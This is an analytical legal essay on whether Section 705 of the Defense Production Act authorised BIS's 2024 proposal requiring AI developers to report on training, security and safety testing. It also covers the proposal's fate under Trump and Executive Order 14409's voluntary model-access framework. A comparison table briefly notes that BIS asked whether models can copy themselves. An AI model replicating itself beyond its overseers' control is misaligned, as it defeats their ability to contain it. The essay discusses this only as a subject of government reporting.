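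That sentence is also the main problem for Mehra's argument. It covers studies of industry's capabilities and doesn't require a shortage. One reason to do a study is to find out whether there is a shortage. Mehra quotes the sentence but bases the argument on the words about administering the Act. Mehra also criticizes parts of the order's general policy statements, such as its concerns about discrimination and labeling AI-generated content, but BIS gave none of these as a reason for the rule.

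Bullock thinks it is hard to make a reasonable argument that the rule was unlawful, and notes that presidents of both parties have used the Act for purposes other than defense production. One example is the supply of natural gas to California during its energy crisis of 2000 and 2001. This shows that "national defense" can be read broadly, but gas is still a supply, so the example does not answer Mehra's point. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) complains that the Act has become a general tool of economic intervention under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". This may be a fair criticism of policy, but it supports the legal case for the rule, because Congress itself expanded the definition.

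The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Mehra thinks courts would probably defer to a president who required AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries. Mehra also says the Act could lawfully be used to require developers to evaluate their models' ability to counter attacks on defense networks. BIS's rule would not have required any testing. The two sides still disagree about how directly each of BIS's questions has to serve defense, and the questions vary considerably in how directly they do.

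| What BIS wanted to know | BIS's reason | Earlier BIS surveys | Support in Section 705 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is training large models or acquiring large clusters | Whether defense manufacturers will have models to use | Routinely ask about production and research | Strong |
| How companies protect models and weights | Whether models are secure enough for military products | Have asked about data security | Strong |
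| How reliable models are | Whether products that use them will cause accidents | Routinely ask about technological capabilities | Fairly strong |
| Whether models help with biological weapons or hacking, or can copy themselves | Whether to invest in countermeasures | Nothing similar among the usual topics | Contestable |

The reason for the last group is less direct. A test showing that a model helps amateurs make a biological weapon reveals a danger to the public, but it bears on the industrial base only because industry might have to supply the vaccines or detectors. By the same reasoning, BIS could require chemical companies to report continually on how poisonous their products are, and a judge might ask what limits that authority. BIS's best answer would have been that the statutory definition of national defense includes homeland security, so preparing industry for an attack is itself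 a defense purpose. Officials had made this harder to argue by describing the reports as a way to check that models were safe before their public release.

### A survey and a standing duty

Most uses of Section 705 have been one-time surveys that end in a written assessment. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a 2021 report by former federal judge Jamie Baker for CSET, a Georgetown University research center, lists earlier BIS studies of rare earth elements, the C-17 military transport plane, underwater acoustics and satellite imagery. There was also a 1994 study of artificial intelligence. Baker called Section 705 "clearly written" and its authority "strong", and thought the government could use it to collect information on AI research and forecast breakthroughs.

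A one-time survey of AI developers, like the one BIS sent in January 2024, is well supported. The government had used the same power to study the same industry 30 years earlier, and Congress wrote industry studies into the law in 2003.

The proposed rule would have gone further. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation objected to reporting that was "ongoing and indefinite", and Bullock agrees that this was new. BIS said it needed an "ongoing assessment" of the AI industry but did not promise a finished study. A critic could also argue that Congress would not have needed to mention industry studies in 2003 if the original power already covered every useful report, and that a study eventually ends.

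This objection has good replies. Congress wrote that the power "includes" industry studies, which suggests that studies are only one example of what it covers. The original sentence also allows the president to require "reports" and "the keeping of such records" by regulation, and people normally keep records over time. Obama's order directs agencies to assess the industrial base "on an ongoing basis". Section 705 does not limit how often BIS may send a survey. If BIS could lawfully send the same companies a questionnaire every January, April, July and October, it is not obvious why a rule with the same dates would be unlawful.

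Section 723 of the Act already requires Commerce to report to Congress each year on offsets, the side benefits that foreign buyers demand when they purchase American weapons. Supporters of the AI rule can cite this requirement as proof that the Act allows regular monitoring. Opponents can answer that Congress specifically required the offsets report and has never required one on AI.

The two limits in Section 705 pose a more practical problem. A survey has a fixed list of questions, so its scope is clear before it goes out. The proposed rule named four topics but also let BIS ask about anything else, with no end date. BIS would have said that its preamble defined the scope and purpose, but a company that received a question far from those topics would have had a decent argument that no one had defined the scope of that inquiry. The closed list of questions that SIIA wanted would therefore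 have made the rule easier to defend in court and easier to follow.

BIS also did not explain in its notice why existing data were inadequate. AI companies had already promised to share some safety information with the government voluntarily. BIS could have argued persuasively that voluntary reports are incomplete and unenforceable, and so neither "adequate" nor "authoritative", and it should have done so in the notice.

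### How much benefit of the doubt BIS would get

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (June 2024), decided less than three months before the proposal, the Supreme Court ended the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. BIS would therefore have had to persuade a court that its reading of Section 705 was the best one. The decision weakened BIS's position less than that of many agencies, because the Court also said that Congress may still give an agency discretion, and gave "appropriate" as an example of a word that leaves flexibility. Section 705 contains both "appropriate" and "in his discretion." A judge would still have had to decide independently what counts as administering the Act.

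Mehra also raises the "major questions" doctrine. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court said that judges should hesitate before finding that Congress gave an agency a power of extraordinary breadth or great economic and political significance. Mehra argues that compliance could be expensive and delay products, and cites the 694 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2024 as evidence of the issue's political importance.

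The argument that the rule had major economic significance is weak, because the rule only required reports. Even if BIS's estimate of 5,000 hours a year was ten times too low and each hour cost $200, the whole industry would spend $10 million a year, while the power-plant rule in *West Virginia* would have cost billions. The argument from political significance is stronger. So is the argument from history, because BIS had never used Section 705 to require indefinite reporting on the safety of a civilian technology. Mehra accepts that courts have mostly applied the major questions doctrine to agency regulations and are more lenient where a president has independent authority, as in foreign affairs. Each side could have drawn support from that distinction, because the rule was an agency regulation that carried out a president's order on national security.

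The doctrine would be a much bigger obstacle to anything resembling licensing. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from LawAI, which also published Bullock's article, calls the Act one of the more promising existing authorities. But it concludes that a robust system for tracking and licensing advanced models "would almost certainly require new legislation".

### Constitutional objections

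Baker expected lawsuits if the government used the Act on AI companies, and listed possible challenges under the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments without developing the arguments.

The First Amendment protects people from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. A week before BIS published its proposal, a federal appeals court ruled in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that part of a California law probably violated the amendment. The law required social media companies to report to the state on how they defined and policed categories such as hate speech. An AI company might have compared BIS's open-ended questions about "risks" to that requirement, since answering them takes judgment as well as records. The attorneys general raised a related concern, warning that Biden's order could lead to "censoring responses in the name of combatting 'disinformation'", according to Fox News.

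The comparison is limited because California was asking for companies' positions on contested political topics and would have published the answers, while BIS mostly wanted facts about training, security and test results and had to keep them confidential. If BIS had used its open-ended powers to ask how a model handles political subjects, the objection would have been far more serious, and the question would also have been hard to connect to the industrial base.

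The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, but courts generally let agencies demand business information if the demand is within the agency's authority, reasonably specific and relevant to its inquiry. A Fourth Amendment challenge would therefore largely have repeated the arguments about the statute. A Fifth Amendment claim would probably have been that the government was taking trade secrets without compensation. The confidentiality rule makes that difficult to show unless officials disclose the secrets.

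### No ruling so far

No court appears to have ruled on whether Section 705 covers AI developers. Courts review final rules, so nobody could have obtained a ruling on the proposed one. None of the companies that received the January survey appears to have challenged it in court.

Bullock predicted in October 2024 that the rule would probably not face a lawsuit even if BIS finalized it. Only a company subject to the rule would probably have the right to sue, and the leading developers did not object in principle. Anthropic asked for reports every six months, more time to answer, clearer definitions and secure handling of the data. OpenAI asked BIS to collect only "standardized" information relevant to national security, and to use it only to ensure that safe, reliable and effective AI remained continuously available. This limit on use would have kept the reports close to the Act's original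 focus on supply and met much of Mehra's objection.

Biden's use of Section 705 is thus a precedent only within the executive branch. In early 2026, the Defense Department reportedly threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication, argued that Biden's order had made it harder for the company to claim that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But the threat probably involved Title I, the power to compel performance, and a company that must provide information under Section 705 is not necessarily subject to that power.

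## What happened after the change of administration

BIS did not issue a final rule in the 101 days between the close of comments on October 11, 2024, and President Trump's inauguration on January 20, 2025. That day, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which rescinded Biden's AI order, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. In a memorandum the same day, he directed agencies to hold back new rules until one of his appointees had reviewed them.

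Trump followed with Executive Order 14179 on January 23, making American dominance in AI the government's policy and telling senior advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action the advisers found to stand in the way of the new policy, or propose doing so.

The proposed rule probably failed because it had not been finalized before the administration changed. A final rule would have remained in effect after Biden's order was revoked, because an agency normally has to go through a new round of notice and comment to repeal a regulation. The new administration could stop a proposal by not finalizing it.

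### The proposal's formal status

BIS appears never to have published a notice withdrawing the proposal. The Unified Agenda, a regular publication listing the rules agencies are working on, identifies it as RIN 0694-AJ55. The spring 2025 edition was the Trump administration's first, according to Baker Botts' *Spring 2025 Unified Agenda Outlines New AI Export Control Framework*. That edition still included the proposal, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* shows it under "Final Rule Stage", the heading for rules whose next step is a final version.

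The 2025 listing is weak evidence that BIS meant to finalize the rule. Export Compliance Daily marks new entries with an asterisk, and this one has none, so BIS had probably carried it over from the Biden administration's last agenda. The government also published a newer agenda in August 2026, so the 2025 listing does not establish the proposal's current status. The *Regulatory Reform Report*, a federal list of regulatory and deregulatory actions that agencies completed in fiscal year 2025, has only one BIS entry, on firearms licenses. The proposal's absence from that list is consistent with its being dormant, although the list may not include withdrawals of rules that never took effect.

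No general law sets a date on which a proposed rule expires, so BIS could in principle still finalize this one. BIS would be wise to ask for new comments first, because the estimate that zero to 15 companies were over the thresholds dates from 2024, and a court might not accept a final rule based on such old facts.

The proposal is separate from two other Commerce measures. In May 2025, the department announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control from that January. In March 2026, it withdrew a draft rule that Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) describes as a restriction on chip exports.

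### What the revocation removed and what it left

BIS cited the Defense Production Act, Obama's 2012 delegation order and Biden's AI order as its authority for the proposal, which is listed in AGORA's database of AI policies as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Of the three, Trump revoked only Biden's order, so Commerce was no longer instructed to collect reports from AI developers but still had the power to do so.

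Section 705 did not change, and Obama's delegation order is still in force. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reports that Trump amended the order's energy provisions by executive order in September 2026. BIS's survey regulations, in Part 702, never depended on the AI order. As long as the Act remains in force, BIS could send AI developers another mandatory survey without a new presidential order.

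Finalizing the rule would be harder. BIS would have to drop its reference to Biden's order and rely on the defense-industry reasons it gave in 2024. Most of the text could work without the order, because it contains its own definition of a dual-use foundation model. But BIS would lose one of its better arguments in court, that it was carrying out a president's national security order.

BIS still runs surveys. In November 2026, Newsroom America carried an announcement that BIS and the Defense Department would survey about 500 organizations on what holds back industrial 3D printing (additive manufacturing) in the defense industry. It is unclear whether BIS has surveyed AI developers again since January 2024, because the public learned of the first survey mainly from officials' remarks.

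### The Act's expiry dates

Section 705 is only available while Congress keeps renewing it. Most of the Act is subject to a sunset clause, and Section 705 is not among the four exempt sections listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Congress has renewed parts of the Act at least 53 times since 1950. The last three renewals were much shorter than the one before them, which lasted six years.

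| Law | Enacted | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Defense authorization act for 2019 | August 2018 | September 30, 2025 |
| No law in force | Lapse from October 1, 2025 | |
| Public Law 119-37 | November 12, 2025 | January 30, 2026 |
| Defense authorization act for 2026 | December 2025 | September 30, 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | September 2, 2026 | December 11, 2026 |

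The lapse lasted about six weeks, until Congress passed *Public Law 119-37* (2025), which also funded the government. The Act's powers had last lapsed in 1990–91, for about ten months.

The latest extension is part of another stopgap funding law, H.R. 6500, which changes the date in the sunset clause from September 30, 2026, to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The House passed it by 370 votes to 48 on September 1, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026), and Trump signed it the next day (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026). As of December 5, 2026, Congress does not appear to have enacted a later renewal, so Section 705 is due to expire in six days.

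A short lapse in the Act is a bigger problem for a rule with fixed filing dates than for a survey, which BIS can postpone. One of the quarterly dates BIS had proposed, October 15, 2025, fell during the lapse. A developer that had trained a large model that September could have argued that the government had no power to demand its notification on the day it was due. The same developer would have owed filings until July 2027, and the Act will have reached an expiry date at least four times before then. Only Congress can fix this, by renewing the Act for longer or exempting Section 705 from expiry.

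### What H.R. 7688 would change

A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would provide a longer renewal, extending the Defense Production Act to September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but the Congressional Research Service found no companion bill in the Senate as of August 13.

The bill would raise the maximum fine from $10,000 to $100,000 for anyone who refuses to provide information under Section 705 and for officials who break the confidentiality rule. The larger fine would still be negligible for a leading AI developer, but it might deter an individual official from leaking a company's answers.

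The bill would also bar the president from using the information power to obtain sensitive personal information, meaning information whose loss or disclosure could cause substantial harm, embarrassment, inconvenience or unfairness. This ban would hardly have affected BIS's proposed questions, which were about models and security. It might have restricted some additions that commenters suggested, such as Palisade Research's proposal that BIS interview employees it picked from a company roster.

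Other provisions of the bill could affect the dispute over what Section 705 allows. The bill would add public health emergency preparedness to the definition of "national defense", which would make it easier to justify questions about whether a model helps people make biological weapons. It would also repeal the annual report on offsets in arms sales, which is the Act's best example of routine, recurring reporting. It would limit Title I, the power over federal contracts, to declared emergencies and disasters. The Congressional Research Service describes no such limit on the power to collect information, so BIS could keep sending surveys in peacetime.

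H.R. 7688 does not require AI companies to report anything. Its most relevant provision would create a subcommittee on emerging technology to consider how AI and other technologies affect activities essential to national defense.

### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, Trump set up a different way for the government to learn about advanced models. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is mainly about cybersecurity. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to design a voluntary framework with AI developers by August 1. Commerce has only a consulting role, through its standards agency, and BIS has no role.

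Under the framework, the NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners.

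| | Proposed rule, 2024 | Executive Order 14409, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone within US reach who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquires a very large cluster | Developers who choose to take part and whose models pass a classified threshold for hacking ability |
| What they disclose | Plans, security measures, test results and answers to BIS's other questions | Access to the model itself |
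| When | Every quarter, including plans for the next six months | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Compulsory? | Yes, with fines or prison for willful refusal | No |

The order partly addresses some criticisms of the BIS proposal. The Center for Data Innovation had wanted thresholds based on performance instead of computing power, and the NSA's threshold is based on performance, though only for hacking. The timing is also better in one respect. Under the BIS schedule, test results could have arrived more than a month after a model's release, whereas a developer in the voluntary framework hands over the model before its trusted partners have it. But BIS could have learned of a training run months before it began, and the order provides no equivalent notice.

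The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy had suggested a similar role for BIS, but this clearinghouse is meant to find and fix flaws in ordinary software, with AI companies' help, rather than to collect reports of dangerous behavior by the models.

In the order, Trump ruled out using the framework as a basis for "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Reporting is not on that list, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, so the order does not prevent BIS from using Section 705 on AI developers. But a revival of the 2024 rule looks unlikely, since in the opening paragraph Trump rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and praised his administration for removing its predecessor's constraints.

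### Whether voluntary access is enough

The best argument for the voluntary approach is that access to a model is more useful than a report about it. A company's account of its own red-team tests depends on which tests it ran and how it chose to describe them, as the Future of Life Institute complained in 2024. Government experts with access to the model can run their own tests, including classified ones that no company could run.

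Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed voluntarily to give Commerce's standards agency access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service says participants may benefit from closer security collaboration with defense and civilian agencies. Only a few companies can build the strongest models, so the government may not need a regulation to reach them. A voluntary framework can also start without a rulemaking or a lawsuit, whereas BIS took more than ten months after Biden's order to publish only a proposal.

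The first objection to a voluntary program is that companies can stay out of it. Those earlier agreements did not include every frontier developer. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the government defines covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. A developer with a worrying test result has the most reason to decline. A company can legally stop taking part, though lying to federal officials is a crime even in a voluntary program.

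The order also leaves out much of what BIS wanted to know. Its threshold is based only on hacking ability, so a model that is poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons would not qualify. It does not cover who owns large computing clusters, how companies protect their model weights, or what they plan to train next. A government that relied on the framework alone could know a lot about one model without knowing how many companies could build its successor.

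What the government does with its access to AI models will affect whether companies keep offering it. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration has also required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress consider how such steps affect industry's compliance. A developer might cooperate early to avoid a sudden order, or might decide that showing officials a powerful model makes such an order more likely.

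State laws provide some evidence that mandatory reporting is workable, which weakens the claim that it would be an intolerable burden. A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to a state agency, usually within 15 days, and to send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold BIS chose, and counts later fine-tuning toward the total, a point BIS had left unclear. New York has enacted a similar law. These laws also slightly weaken the case for a federal rule because some of the information now exists anyway, but the confidential reports go to the states and contain little about the defense industry.

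Pending proposals in Congress include H.R. 6356, which would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, and a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, which would set out frameworks for transparency and security testing. These proposals show that some legislators want more than the current arrangements provide, but they are not evidence that voluntary access has failed.

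Settling the matter would require knowing how many developers take part in the voluntary framework, how early they hand over their models, and whether officials find dangers that the companies missed. On the defense industry, the critics have the better argument, since the framework was not designed to count companies or clusters. On dangerous hacking abilities, the government could well learn more from the framework than it would have from BIS's questionnaires, provided that the leading developers take part. The government could also use both approaches, since BIS could send a mandatory survey to any developer that stayed out of the framework, as long as Congress keeps Section 705 in force.
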